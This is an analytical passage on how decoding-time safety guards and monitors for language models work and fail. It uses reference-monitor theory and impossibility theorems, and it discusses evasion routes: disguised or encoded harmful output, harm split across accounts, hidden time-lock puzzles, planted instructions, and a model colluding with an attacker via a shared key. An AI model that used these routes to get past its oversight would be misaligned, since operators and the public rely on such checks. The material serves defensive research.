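A filter would have to catch about 99.5% of the disguised harm to reduce harm to 9% on this prompt. The same high detection rate can therefore leave very different amounts of harm, depending on what the guard does after it detects something.

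Filtering can increase total harm if the guard also removes safe answers by mistake. Suppose the guard in the second row wrongly removes one refusal in five, perhaps because the refusal names the dangerous subject. That leaves 4% refusals and 90% disguised harm, so total harm rises from 95% to 90/94, or 95.7%. This happens whenever the guard removes a larger share of the safe answers than of the harmful ones. The theorem that filtering never makes a model less safe doesn't apply here, because it assumes an exact value function.

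Stopping has a drawback that the table doesn't show. If the guard stops an answer to a harmless user by mistake, the user gets half an answer or nothing, whereas with a filter the model could usually continue in another harmless way. An operator with many ordinary users may reasonably prefer a filter for that reason.

### Retrying after a flag

Rolling back flagged text and trying again falls between filtering and stopping. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, prove a formula for a sampler that rejects unsuitable candidates and gives up after R tries. Applied to the example, it gives:

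harm after up to R tries = m / (r + m) × (1 − (1 − r − m)ᴿ)

With one try (R = 1), this equals m, the same result as stopping. As R grows, it approaches the result for filtering. On the first prompt, the probability of disguised harm is 10% with one try, 16% with two and 19.6% with three.

On the last prompt in the table, the probability of harm rises from 9% with one try to 38% with six, the most tries that the rollback system CARE allows. CARE's steering could lower that figure if it works on disguised answers.

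Users can retry by sending the request again. For the first prompt, the probability that at least one of ten independent attempts produces disguised harm is 94% under filtering and 65% under stopping. Stopping is therefore much more useful if the operator also limits repeated attempts.

### What the published guarantees cover

The mathematical guarantees for these guards still hold in the example, but they concern answers that the guard's scoring rule rates as safe, and this rule rates both refusals and disguised harm as safe. On the first prompt, filtering raises the share of answers rated safe from 40% to 100%, while the share that is actually safe rises from 30% to 75%. On the second prompt, the rated share rises from 95% to 100%, and the true share only from 5% to 5.3%. The proof by Einbinder and colleagues still holds because it works for any way of labelling finished answers as safe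 or unsafe.

A statistical certificate has the same limit. Kang, Chen and Li (2026), in *C-SafeGen*, describe a guard that checks an answer claim by claim, where a claim is a stretch of text ending at a natural break such as a full stop. If a separate guardrail model rates the text unsafe, the software goes back and the model rewrites the latest claim. They define the risk of an answer as:

risk = 1 − (guardrail model's score for "safe")

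They then measure this risk on N sample answers and calculate an upper limit for the average risk, which holds with probability 1 − δ. If all N answers have a measured risk of zero, the limit simplifies to 1 − δ^(1/N). With 100 answers and δ = 5%, it is about 3%. If the guardrail model gave every surviving answer in the example a perfect score, a filter could be certified at this limit on both prompts, although true harm is 25% on the first and 95% on the second.

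In the tests, the measured risk stayed below the chosen limit of 10% in every certified configuration, even on prompts with text optimized to get past the model's safety training. But guardrail models made the measurements, so the tests support the statistics without showing that those models judge disguised text correctly.

*Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that gives each answer a safety budget and subtracts a cost for every harmful step. The paper proves that the best possible policy stays within the budget with probability 1, provided that a policy with finite cost exists. A learned model sets the costs, so disguised harm that it scores at zero uses none of the budget. In practice the method has to search for good answers, and 91.04% of answers stayed within the budget for one model and 100% for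 another that already had safety training. The paper leaves jailbreaks to future work.

Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, make the general point that complying with a specified rule doesn't by itself establish safety. A guarantee of compliance is still useful to an operator. If the software carries out the rule correctly, any remaining harm has to come from the rule, so the operator knows to examine the rule.

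The kind of mistake a guard makes also matters. Einbinder and colleagues added random noise to their value estimates, with twice the spread of the estimates themselves. The share of answers rated harmless rose by one percentage point on HH-RLHF and fell by six on PKU-SafeRLHF and three on BeaverTails. The filter therefore worked fairly well despite random errors. Disguise exploits a consistent error, in which the guard misjudges a whole class of answers in the same direction, so an attacker can aim for that class.

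Comparing several models can give a guarantee without a scoring rule. The sampler that Kalai and colleagues propose draws an answer from a randomly chosen model and tends to keep it only if enough of the other models give it a similar probability. Its chance of producing any given kind of harm is at most R times the average chance for the safest s models, where the operator chooses s. Suppose two of three models produce disguised harm 1% of the time and the third does so 90% of the time. With s = 2 and R = 4, the limit is 4%, even if no classifier could recognize the disguise.

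Kalai and colleagues tried this on 30 image prompts with three sources, one of which hid a fictitious credit card number in its pictures. The sampler never returned a picture with a hidden number. It gave up on 37% of the prompts when allowed one try and on none when allowed four. The method is harder to use on text, because even harmless models often give very different probabilities to the same long answer, which would make the sampler give up often. They also expect the method to help less against jailbreaks, since one jailbreak often works on many models, and repeated requests add to the risk.

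### What changes when the guard works token by token

Real guards act before an answer is finished, which can make the outcome better or worse than in the example. Suppose every refusal starts with "Sorry" and every harmful answer, plain or disguised, starts with "Sure". On the first prompt, "Sure" has a probability of 70%. A filter that judges only the text so far accepts both openings. After "Sure", it removes the plain continuation once the harm becomes visible, so all of the 70% goes to disguised harm and the total probability of a harmful answer doesn't fall.

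A filter that looks ahead does much better on this prompt. The guard rates only one in seven answers that start with "Sure" as ending safely, so a threshold of 0.5 removes that opening and the model always refuses. This also blocks the disguised harm, even though the guard rates it safe, because it shares an opening with the plain harm. The filter doesn't help on the second prompt, where 95% of the answers that start with "Sure" are disguised harm that the guard rates safe, so the opening passes and harm stays at 95%.

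Researchers have studied the same gap in models forced to follow a grammar. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that writes five binary digits at random, with a rule that a string starting with 0 must continue with zeros. The rule allows 17 strings, so each should have a probability of 1/17. Filtering digit by digit instead gives 00000 a probability of 1/2, because the model starts with 0 half the time and the filter then forces the rest. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) explains that an exact correction would weight each token by the chance that the model goes on to finish an acceptable answer. In the "Sorry" and "Sure" example, these weights restore the 75% and 25% from the original calculation.

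The binary-digit example also casts doubt on a theorem in *C-SafeGen*. Kang and colleagues state that rewriting flagged claims gives exactly the same probabilities as filtering whole answers, provided that every answer with a flagged opening counts as unsafe. The example meets this condition if each digit is a claim, but rewriting only the latest digit still gives 00000 a probability of 1/2. Restarting the whole answer after a flag would give the same probabilities as filtering.

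The example also assumes that disguised answers are as useful as plain ones. A model may write poorly in the disguise, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) tests for this kind of loss in usefulness on difficult science questions. If half of the disguised answers were usable, the harm reaching the recipient after filtering would be 12.5% on the first prompt and about 47% on the second.

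## Judging the guards as reference monitors

The calculation above used invented detection rates. Before anyone has measured how much a guard catches, we can still judge it from its design by comparing it with a reference monitor, a concept from computer security.

### Three requirements from 1972

In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share the same computers. This created a new danger that a malicious user with a legitimate account could write a program to take control of the machine. Anderson (1972) reported in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* that the commercial systems of the time could not withstand such a user, and proposed building new ones around a reference monitor.

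The monitor works from a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each file, program or device. Each cell lists the permitted actions, such as reading or writing. When a program tries to reach a file, the monitor looks up the cell and allows or refuses the access. Anderson set three requirements for this mechanism:

- The system always invokes it, so no access avoids the check.
- It is tamperproof.
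- It is small enough for people to analyze and test completely.

Exempting some programs from the check doesn't relax these requirements. Anderson counted any exempt program as part of the security mechanism, so it too had to be tamperproof and small enough to verify. One Honeywell system failed for this reason. Its hardware kept each user's program within the memory assigned to it, but the check was off while the operating system worked on the user's behalf. The operating system and its supporting software had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, too many to verify, and testers had already broken in several times.

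Anderson insisted on verification because the result of a break-in test depends on the skill of the test team, and if the team finds nothing, the security of the system is still unknown.

Three years later, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder described complete mediation, the principle that a system must check every access to every object. They applied it to start-up, recovery and maintenance as well as normal use, and were skeptical of shortcuts that reuse the result of an earlier check.

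They also recommended listing what users may do and refusing everything else. A mistake in such a list usually blocks a legitimate user, who notices, while a mistake in a list of forbidden actions lets someone in, possibly unnoticed. Decoding-time guards can fail in the second way because they release whatever they don't rate as harmful. A chatbot that could only choose from approved answers would avoid this but would be far less useful.

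### What a stopping guard can enforce

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) works out which rules a monitor can enforce if it watches a program step by step and can intervene only by stopping it. One such rule is that a program may not send messages after reading a file. To enforce it, the monitor remembers whether the program has read a file and, if it has, stops the program when it tries to send a message.

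Such a monitor doesn't know what the program will do later, so it has to judge each run by the steps so far. Schneider proved that it can therefore enforce only safety properties. In this technical sense, a rule is a safety property if every violation becomes final at some step. For every run σ that breaks the rule, there is a step i such that:

σ₁ … σᵢ, followed by any continuation, also breaks the rule

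The rule about messages qualifies because nothing the program does later can undo the sending. A rule that every program must eventually get to use the printer doesn't qualify, because a program could still get its turn however long it has waited.

For a text guard, the steps are tokens. If harm depends only on the text that the recipient has seen, "never display usable harmful content" is a safety property, because later text can't undo the display. Schneider's theorem therefore doesn't rule out a perfect stopping guard. But recognizing the token that completes the harm is hard. Schneider pointed out a similar difficulty with the message rule, which works only if the designer has identified every way to send a message, including obscure ones. A text guard likewise has to recognize harmful content in every disguise, including new ones.

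Rules about information flow limit what a recipient can infer. They are not safety properties, because a single run can't show whether they were broken. For example, whether the answer "yes" reveals a secret depends on what the answer would have been if the secret were different. Similarly, two people can agree that the choice between two harmless sentences will carry a message, and a guard that reads only the chosen sentence can't detect it.

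A monitor can still prevent such a flow by enforcing a stricter rule, but it will then block some harmless runs too. StreamGuard and value-filtered decoding make the same tradeoff when they block an opening that will probably turn harmful, since some of its continuations would have been harmless. Schneider's limit still applies to both guards, because they compute their forecasts from the text so far.

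When harm is spread over several turns, whether a monitor can detect it depends on what counts as a run. If a run is a whole conversation and the guard reads all of it, the violation is visible in the steps so far. But if an attacker divides the questions among several accounts, each conversation may comply with the rule, and the operator would have to link the accounts before any monitor could detect the violation.

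### What holding text back adds

A filtering guard replaces a rejected token with a permitted one and continues. Schneider concluded that this kind of substitution doesn't enlarge the set of enforceable rules. The theorem is about which answers can get out, not how often they do, so it is consistent with the earlier calculation, in which filtering and stopping left very different amounts of harm.

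*Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) showed that a monitor can enforce more rules if it can delay steps by suppressing them and inserting them later. The monitor holds back a sequence that doesn't yet comply, lets the program carry on as if the steps had happened, and releases the steps once the sequence complies. Databases treat transactions in a similar way.

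Suppose a medical chatbot may quote a dangerous home remedy only if it then warns against it. A guard that can only stop the answer must either block every such quotation or display it even though a warning may not follow. A guard with a buffer can hold the quotation until the warning appears, then release both.

If every run eventually ends, a monitor with this power can enforce any rule that allows doing nothing, as long as a program can decide whether a finished run complies. A language model's answers do end, so a guard that withheld each answer until it was complete could enforce any such rule about the text. Other theorems address whether a program can decide that a text is harmless.

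Existing guards have this power only over the text they hold back. SentGuard holds one sentence at a time, and the rollback system CARE holds 40 tokens. A token monitor without a buffer doesn't have it, because the user has already seen the words. Ligatti and colleagues give a similar example, in which a monitor can't pretend to send an email if the program needs the reply before it can continue.

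They also define a monitor as properly enforcing a rule when everything it lets out complies and every run that already complied comes out with its meaning unchanged. For a text guard, this means no misses and no false positives. The monitors in the tests described earlier had both.

### Does every harmful output pass a check?

SafeDecoding fails Anderson's requirement that the system always invoke the monitor, because it acts only on the first two tokens. The original model writes the rest unguarded, so it is an exempt program in Anderson's sense and therefore part of the security mechanism. The model would then have to be tamperproof and verifiable too, but the guard exists because nobody can rely on the model to refuse.

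The in-decoding probe that checks a random 20% of steps also fails. If it picks steps independently, a harmful passage of ten tokens has an 11% chance of containing no check. A later check may catch the passage, but possibly after the user has read it.

Other guards act at every token, but their checks don't always prevent a token's release. *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding* chooses its mode based on the models' agreement over a block of tokens, then keeps that mode for the text that follows. Saltzer and Schroeder distrusted reusing earlier results in this way. The exponential tilt never forbids a token outright. Value-filtered decoding rejects tokens, but after K failures it outputs the highest-scoring rejected token. Qwen3Guard and StreamGuard intervene only after two flagged tokens in a row, so without a buffer the user can see at least the first of them.

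SentGuard and ADTGuard come closest to being reference monitors, because they check all the text before release. On the Air Force's computers, reading a file happened inside the machine, so the hardware could route it through the monitor. But the recipient of a disguised answer recovers its meaning after release, on another computer or with pen and paper, so a guard can check every token and still have no control over access to the harmful meaning.

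The operator also has to guard every channel through which the model can output text. A monitor on the final answer doesn't cover the model's visible reasoning or the files it writes unless someone connects the monitor to those too.

### Who can tamper with the guard?

Anyone with the model's weights can run it without the guard, so every guard discussed here fails this requirement for openly released models. On a company's own servers, users can't change the guard's code, weights or thresholds, which is an advantage over safety rules written into the prompt.

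In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) applied Anderson's criteria to defenses for AI agents, which are language models that act through tools such as a file editor or a web browser. Rules in the system prompt met none of the three criteria, because the model may ignore the rules, untrusted text in the same input can override them, and nobody can verify their effect on a neural network. Checks outside the model could be tamperproof and impossible to bypass.

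They also found a limit to this advantage. In one experiment, a separate model that judged an agent's actions received text that the agent controlled. Decoding-time guards similarly receive input that an attacker can influence, because the prompt affects both the answer that a text monitor reads and the hidden states that other monitors read. SafeDecoding's safety-tuned copy reads the prompt itself, so a disguise that works on the original model may also work on the copy.

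Whether this counts as tampering is debatable. An ordinary reference monitor also receives requests that an attacker has chosen, and it remains tamperproof if it handles them correctly. Nobody knows which inputs lead a trained guard to a wrong verdict, but that is better described as a failure of verification. It is closer to tampering if the guard is a general language model that follows instructions, because the text under review can then contain instructions for the guard.

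### Can anyone verify the guard?

Anderson considered 200,000 to 300,000 instructions too many to verify. ADTGuard, one of the smallest guards here, has about 16 million trainable parameters, and StreamGuard's tested version has 8 billion. Parameters and instructions aren't directly comparable, but instructions are easier to check because an analyst can read one and work out what it does. Nobody can yet do this for the millions of parameters in a trained scorer and show that it recognizes every harmful text.

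Testing every input is also impossible, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ sequences of just ten tokens. Developers can measure a guard's error rate on a sample, but that rate applies only to similar texts, and an attacker can choose texts unlike those in the sample.

The software around the scorer is much easier to verify than the scorer itself. A short program can hold each sentence, request a score and release the sentence only if the score is below a threshold. Engineers could check that no path through this program skips the scorer and that a crash blocks the text. They would then know that the service displays only text the scorer has passed, but not that the text is harmless.

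The verdicts in the table assume that the service runs the guard on its own servers. "Always invoked" refers to the visible text, because none of the guards can check what the recipient later recovers from it.

| Guard | Always invoked? | Tamperproof? | Small enough to verify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDecoding | No: it acts on two tokens | Partly: the attacker's prompt also reaches the safety-tuned copy | No: it needs a second full-size model |
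| *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding* | Partly: it stays permissive while the models agree | Partly: the attacker's prompt also reaches the small model | No: the small model has 1.1 billion parameters |
| In-decoding probe | No: it checks 20% of steps | Partly: the attacker influences the text it checks | No: it relies on the model's own judgment of safety |
| Exponential tilt | Partly: it acts on every token but forbids none | Partly: the attacker influences the text it scores | The formula is, but the value estimate is not |
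| Value-filtered decoding | Partly: it can output a rejected token | Partly: the prompt affects the hidden states | The cut-off rule is, but the value network is not |
| Streaming Content Monitor, Qwen3Guard and StreamGuard | Partly: without a buffer, users may see text before the verdict | Partly: the attacker influences the text they read | No: they have up to 8 billion parameters |
| SentGuard | Yes: it checks each sentence before release | Partly: the attacker influences the text it reads | The buffer is, but the trained classifier is not |
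| ADTGuard | Yes: it checks each token before release | Partly: the prompt affects the hidden states | No: it has about 16 million trainable parameters |

### Are the criteria fair to a text guard?

A defender of these guards could reply that Anderson designed the criteria for another problem. His monitor protects objects that an administrator can list, and its rules refer to users, files and permissions. Nobody can list every harmful meaning or every sentence that could express one. On this view, we should expect a text guard to fail the criteria, and we can infer little from that failure about how useful the guard is.

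The early literature supports part of this reply. Saltzer and Schroeder concentrated on direct access to stored information. They left out protection based on what the data contain, noting that someone might infer a protected fact from statistics without opening the record. They also wrote that controls on information after its release were rare and incomplete.

However, the criteria still help determine what an operator can promise. A file system that meets them can guarantee that a user without permission won't read a file through it. A text guard can't guarantee the same for a dangerous procedure, even if that is because its task is harder. The reply is a good argument against dismissing the guards, but it doesn't justify treating them as a complete barrier.

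Anderson thought restricting what users could do made security much easier. Computers in 1972 couldn't safely run arbitrary programs for users with mixed clearances, but he considered a secure query system feasible if trusted staff built it and users had no other access to the machine. The monitor then had to check only a limited set of requests. Tool calls can restrict an AI agent in much the same way.

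### Why tool calls can meet the criteria

A tool call is a structured request for an action. A request to send a payment, for example, has separate fields for the amount and the recipient. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from a security company, distinguishes a judge of generated content, which decides whether the content is acceptable, from a monitor of actions, which decides whether one fully specified action may take effect. The paper's proposed standard binds each approval to the exact action, so changing the recipient requires a new decision.

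The result is precise enough to test directly. In each of 100 trials with a sample payment system, 32 processes tried to use the same approval at once, and exactly one succeeded. There is no equally clear test of whether a paragraph is dangerous. But Wu and colleagues don't claim complete mediation, so whoever installs the system has to make sure that no payment can avoid the check.

*Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) describes the Agentic Reference Monitor (ARM), which checks every tool call before it runs and every result before the agent sees it. ARM ranks sources by trust, from the operator's instructions (highest) to descriptions supplied by the tools (lowest). Data derived from several sources gets the lowest of their ranks. ARM then applies fixed rules to determine whether the agent may use the data for a sensitive action, so no language model has to judge the request.

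ARM also records refusals, because a refusal can reveal that a protected file exists. Nobody can trace a refusal's influence through the model's internal computation, so as a cautious approximation ARM treats the next tool call as possibly influenced by it. ARM blocked all three attack scenarios it was tested on, while a simpler tracking system blocked none. Each decision took less than a millisecond. Three scenarios are enough to show that the design works as intended, but too few to estimate how often it would fail.

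A carelessly placed tool monitor can also fail the requirement of complete mediation. Li, Huang and colleagues tested three coding agents and found that a file write blocked in one tool could still go through another. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by putting the monitor outside the agent's virtual machine. Every change to the user's files and every network request has to cross the virtual machine's boundary, whichever tool or program produced it.

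Kairos can release an action, refuse it, or hold it while the agent continues on a temporary copy of the files. Ligatti and colleagues studied this power to suppress and insert steps. Kairos decides most cases by written rules and leaves the rest to a language model or a person, neither of which can override a refusal by the rules.

In tests on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks, attackers planted instructions in material that the agent read. These attacks succeeded 47.0% of the time without a defense and 2.7% with Kairos. The agent completed 85.1% of ordinary tasks with Kairos and 82.7% without it. Without the less reliable judge, Kairos refused every action that the rules couldn't approve, and the agent completed only 42.7% of tasks. The attack success rate was about the same with or without the judge. On a different set of tests, where the attacker adapted to the defense, Kairos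 reduced the attack success rate from 52.4% to 8.8%.

Hempel and colleagues guarantee that no action takes effect outside the virtual machine until the monitor releases it, provided that the monitor and the isolation work correctly. They measure how accurately the monitor decides which actions to release, but don't guarantee that its decisions are right. A text guard with a buffer could offer a similar guarantee about what passes through the scorer, along with a measured error rate for the scorer's verdicts.

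Disguise remains a problem for tool monitors when their decisions depend on content. Kairos recognizes private data by matching values, and Hempel and colleagues assume that the agent doesn't deliberately transform those values to hide their origin. If it does, the monitor still controls every action but may allow one that carries the disguised data. They also don't consider harm from the text of the agent's answer.

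Kairos and ARM both treat the user as trustworthy and defend against hostile material that the agent encounters. When a chatbot's answer contains disguised harm, the user is usually hostile and wants the text itself. Tool monitors could stop such a user from making the agent take a forbidden action, but they offer little protection against a harmful answer.

### What a fallible filter can still do

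Saltzer and Schroeder regarded their principles as warnings, and advised designers to check whether any violation mattered. They also discussed the work factor, which compares the effort needed to get past a mechanism with the attacker's resources. For example, there are 26⁴ = 456,976 four-letter passwords. That may be enough against someone typing guesses at a terminal, but a computer that tries a million a second can try them all in less than half a second.

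A text guard can increase the effort an attack takes in the same way. If it lowers the chance of success from 50% to 1% per independent attempt, the average number of attempts needed rises from 2 to 100. If the guard also flags every failed attempt and the operator closes an account after three flags, the chance of success before the account closes is about 3% (1 − 0.99³). An attacker with many accounts can keep going, so the benefit depends partly on how hard it is to open new ones.

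This estimate fails once somebody finds a disguise that works nearly every time. Most of the work is then in finding the disguise, and anyone who learns of it can skip most of that work. Saltzer and Schroeder warned that the time needed to find a flaw is very hard to estimate. A guard may therefore work well against ordinary users for months and then offer little protection against people who know the new method.

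Records can help the operator respond. In Saltzer and Schroeder's example, the owners of a military plan can replace it if they know that an enemy has seen it. An operator who discovers a successful disguise can limit further losses by closing accounts and retraining the guard, but can't make a dangerous procedure useless to someone who has already read it.

A fallible guard is easiest to justify when other layers catch what it misses. Suppose a prompt classifier and an output guard each miss 10% of attacks. If their errors are independent, only 1% of attacks get past both. If they miss the same attacks, 10% still get through, and an attacker who knows a disguise that works on both can use it every time. Operators therefore benefit more from layers that fail in different ways, such as a text classifier combined with limits on repeated attempts.

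Adding a layer that only stops answers can't let out anything that the other layers would have blocked. Schneider showed that when monitors of this kind are combined, an output has to satisfy every monitor's rule. Filters, however, can raise the probability of disguised harm by removing other answers. Stopping guards still add false positives. Two guards that each interrupt 0.5% of harmless conversations may together interrupt up to 1%.

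## What theorems say about filtering outputs

Nobody can test a trained scorer on every possible text, but a perfect scorer might still exist. Three groups of researchers have proved limits on filtering that better engineering can't remove, given certain assumptions about the model, the recipient or the guard's computing time. Real systems only partly meet those assumptions.

### If the recipient can undo the disguise

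Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, distinguish syntactic rules, which concern the text itself (such as a ban on certain words), from semantic rules, which concern its meaning (such as a ban on instructions for a crime). Their theorem is about semantic rules and filters that read only the output. It has two main assumptions:

- Harm survives any transformation that the recipient can undo. If a text x is forbidden and the recipient can turn g(x) back into x, then g(x) is forbidden too.
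- The model can apply any such transformation to its answer when a user asks for it.

The filter lacks information about which transformations the recipient can undo. According to the theorem, a filter under these conditions is consistent only if it permits every output or forbids every output.

The proof starts with a rule that permits text A and forbids text B. One possible transformation swaps A and B and leaves all other text unchanged. If the model applies it to B, the output is A, and a recipient who knows about the swap can recover B. The filter receives only A, so it can't tell whether a swap took place. Since the recipient may know about the swap, the first assumption makes A forbidden, which contradicts the rule. The same argument applies to every permitted text, so a rule that forbids any text must forbid all of them. The proof also works when answers have a maximum length, as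 they do in real systems.

The proof treats a text as forbidden if it might be a disguise. An operator who accepts some risk can instead estimate how likely that is, and for most texts it is very unlikely. Someone who knows that A stands for B must already have B, so the swap in the proof gives them nothing new. A real attacker needs a general rule, such as a cipher, that works on answers they haven't seen. Glukhov and colleagues similarly note that attackers usually don't know which outputs the filter permits. Simple ciphers produce text that looks nothing like ordinary prose, so a filter could catch them by blocking unreadable text. This would also block some harmless text, and it would miss disguises that read like normal writing.

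Giving the filter more information also helps. In *Position*, a revised version of the paper, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) say that the theorem doesn't cover filters that read the user's input as well as the output. If the conversation contains the instructions for a disguise, a guard that reads the conversation could in principle undo the disguise. Most of the streaming classifiers described earlier read the prompt, so the theorem doesn't show that they must fail. The theorem also doesn't cover guards that read the model's hidden states, though Glukhov and colleagues doubt that anyone could give firm guarantees for those.

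The assumption about the model was optimistic in 2023, when language models often made arithmetic mistakes. Glukhov and colleagues expected tools such as code interpreters to compensate, since a model can use them to run a transformation instead of working it out token by token. The assumption has become more realistic as models and their tools have improved.

The paper's remedy is to permit only answers from an approved list, with blanks for details such as names and dates. An encoded answer would almost never match one on the list. However, choosing one of N approved answers can carry log₂ N bits, so even this filter leaks a little. Leaking a text of 1,000 characters at 8 bits each would take 8,000 questions with two approved answers, or 800 with 1,024. An operator could notice or limit that many questions.

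### Combining permitted answers

A filter can judge every answer correctly and still fail if the harm comes from putting the answers together. Glukhov and colleagues write a forbidden text w as:

w = S(e₁, e₂, …, eₙ)

Each e is a piece that the filter permits, and S is the structure that joins the pieces. The paper credits Isaac Asimov with an early version of the idea. In his story, several robots that are forbidden to harm people each carry out an innocent-looking step, and together the steps poison someone.

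A user can ask for the pieces in separate conversations, through separate accounts or from different companies' models. A filter that judges one answer at a time has no record of the others, and even an operator who links a user's accounts can't check what other companies' models wrote. Reading the prompt may not help either, because a request for a harmless piece can be harmless too. This argument also applies to syntactic rules, which the theorem doesn't cover.

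Its main weakness is that the user must know S. Any useful filter permits the letters that make up a forbidden text, but they are useless to someone who doesn't know the order. The pieces are most useful to a skilled person who has a plan and lacks a few parts. A beginner gains much less, unless the model also supplies the plan. Glukhov and colleagues therefore say people must assess the practical risk case by case.

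### When a perfect guard can exist

Amer and colleagues ask when an exact guard exists for a fixed policy, meaning a set of forbidden texts. A guard is a program that reads the prompt and the output and always returns a verdict. It is exact if it blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. A policy is decidable if some algorithm can determine in finite time whether any text is forbidden. They prove that for a model that can produce every finite text, an exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable.

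An algorithm that decides the policy can serve as the guard, which proves one half of the theorem. For the other half, suppose an exact guard exists and someone wants to know whether a text w is forbidden. They can try all combinations of prompts and random choices, in a fixed order, until one makes the model produce w. This search always ends because the model can produce every text. They then give the guard that prompt and w, and its verdict answers the question. An exact guard therefore provides an algorithm for deciding the policy, so it can't exist if the policy is undecidable.

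A guard for an undecidable policy must also make infinitely many mistakes. If it made only finitely many, a programmer could attach a list of corrections and get an exact guard. Two consequences follow:

- A guard that never misses a forbidden text must block infinitely many permitted ones.
- A guard that never blocks a permitted text must let infinitely many forbidden ones through.

Using a language model as the guard doesn't avoid this. Neither does randomizing the guard's decisions, because the guard will still be wrong at least half the time on some output.

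The blocked texts may matter for safety as well as convenience. Amer and colleagues point out that a cautious guard could block a warning or a remedy that someone needs. But the theorem only counts texts, so it doesn't show whether the blocked ones are valuable or gibberish.

The table gives their results for several policies. Except in the last row, the texts can be of any length.

| What the policy forbids | Can an exact guard exist? | Reason |
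|---|---|---|
| Texts that contain a phrase from a fixed list | Yes | A simple program can scan for the phrases |
| False statements of arithmetic, but no true ones | No | By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, no program can list all the true statements |
| Programs that ever perform a harmful action | No | The guard could tell whether any program finishes |
| Programs that perform a harmful action within a set number of steps | Yes | The guard can run the program for that many steps |
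| Messages that lead an ideal recipient to perform a harmful action | No | The message could contain any program |
| Any fixed set of texts, when outputs have a maximum length | Yes, in principle | There are finitely many possible outputs |

The result about harmful programs follows from a theorem by Alan Turing. For any program Q, we can write a new program that runs Q and deletes the user's files if Q finishes. The new program is harmful exactly when Q finishes. A perfect guard could therefore determine whether any program finishes, and Turing proved that no algorithm can do this.

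The ideal recipient in the fifth row can carry out any program without error and has unlimited time and memory. No person is like this, and Amer and colleagues say the result isn't a theorem about persuasion. The policy a chatbot operator most often wants is roughly "no dangerous procedures that a person could follow", which isn't among the undecidable policies in the table. It would need a precise definition before anyone could say whether it is decidable.

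If a policy forbids infinitely many texts, no single algorithm can determine from every guard's code whether that guard blocks them all. People can still prove that a particular guard does, and the proof is trivial for one that blocks every text.

### Watching for an action or judging a text

For some harms, an operator can avoid the problem by checking at a different point. Suppose a model writes a program and the operator wants to prevent the program from deleting files. A guard that reads the program has to predict what it will do, which no guard can always do correctly. A monitor that watches the program run only has to recognize the command to delete a file and stop the program before the command takes effect. Amer and colleagues show that such a monitor can be exact, meaning that it stops every harmful action and never interrupts a program that hasn't attempted one.

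This requires a list of the harmful actions and a monitor that observes every action and can stop it. The tool monitors in the previous section are meant to meet these conditions, which is easier for them because a tool call specifies the action.

If the harm lies in delivering a text, the monitor loses this advantage, because it must decide before delivery whether the text is forbidden, as the guard did. Any text could be awaiting delivery, so an exact monitor would again provide an algorithm for deciding the policy, which is impossible if the policy is undecidable. Checking after every token doesn't help, because the monitor still needs a correct verdict by the time the text is complete. This is compatible with Schneider's theorem about which rules a stopping monitor can enforce, since a rule can meet the theorem's conditions and still require a test that no program can carry out.

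The same output can fall on either side of this line, depending on where it is used. If the operator runs the model's program in an isolated environment, a monitor can stop the program when it issues a harmful command. If the user downloads the program, the guard has to judge it as text. A chatbot answer for a human reader is nearly always like the downloaded program, because the operator can't observe or stop what the reader does with it.

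### When the filter has less time than the model

A guard that could in principle reach the right verdict may not have time to do so. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves such a limit for filters that screen prompts. The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to create but takes a set amount of computation to open, and running more computers in parallel can't substantially shorten the wait. Opening this version involves squaring a number repeatedly, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by the product of two secret primes. Anyone who knows the primes can take a shortcut, but there seems to be no way to skip steps without them. Decades of experience support this assumption, though nobody has proved it.

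The proof starts with a program that writes innocent prompts using random numbers. An attacker replaces those numbers with a puzzle that hides a harmful request and also looks random, so the resulting prompt reads like an innocent one. Ball and colleagues then define a model that recovers the numbers from the prompt, solves the puzzle and answers the hidden request. A filter that doesn't have time to solve the puzzle can distinguish this prompt from an innocent one barely better than chance. It must therefore let harmful prompts through or block innocent ones too.

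This result holds only under two conditions. The innocent prompts must be varied enough to hide a puzzle, which seems realistic for a chatbot with millions of users. The filter must also be much faster than the model. If the puzzle takes t steps, the theorem covers filters that run for less than about tᵉ steps, for some e between 0 and 1. If e were 0.5, a puzzle of a trillion steps would defeat only filters that run for less than about a million steps. The theorem doesn't give a value of e for any real system, so an operator can't use it to determine whether a guard that uses a tenth of the model's compute uses too little.

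The result is stronger when the attacker shares a secret key with the model. The filter can then fail even if it has far more time than the model, and the proof relies on a weaker cryptographic assumption. But this requires a model that cooperates with the attacker.

Ball and colleagues admit that the model in their main proof is contrived, but they argue that an outside filter with no access to a model's weights should work on any model, so one counterexample is enough to refute a general guarantee. They compare it to a weakness in Ethereum, a blockchain platform, that seemed artificial until thieves used it in 2016 to steal over $60 million. Their argument is a good answer to claims that a filter works for every model, but it is much weaker evidence about a particular model that an operator has trained and tested. However, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) report in *Computational Barriers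 to Filtering for AI Alignment* that a later attack inspired by the same idea worked on several production models.

The prompt theorem also does not rule out a decoding-time guard. The special model answers the hidden request in the usual way, so if the answer is in plain words, the guard still has readable text to score. The theorem is therefore a reason not to rely on a prompt classifier alone, and it gives some support for checking the output too.

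### What carries over from prompts to outputs

Ball and colleagues prove a separate theorem for outputs. In it, a model hides the puzzle in the random choices it makes while writing an answer, and even a filter that runs for longer than the model cannot distinguish that answer from an ordinary harmless one.

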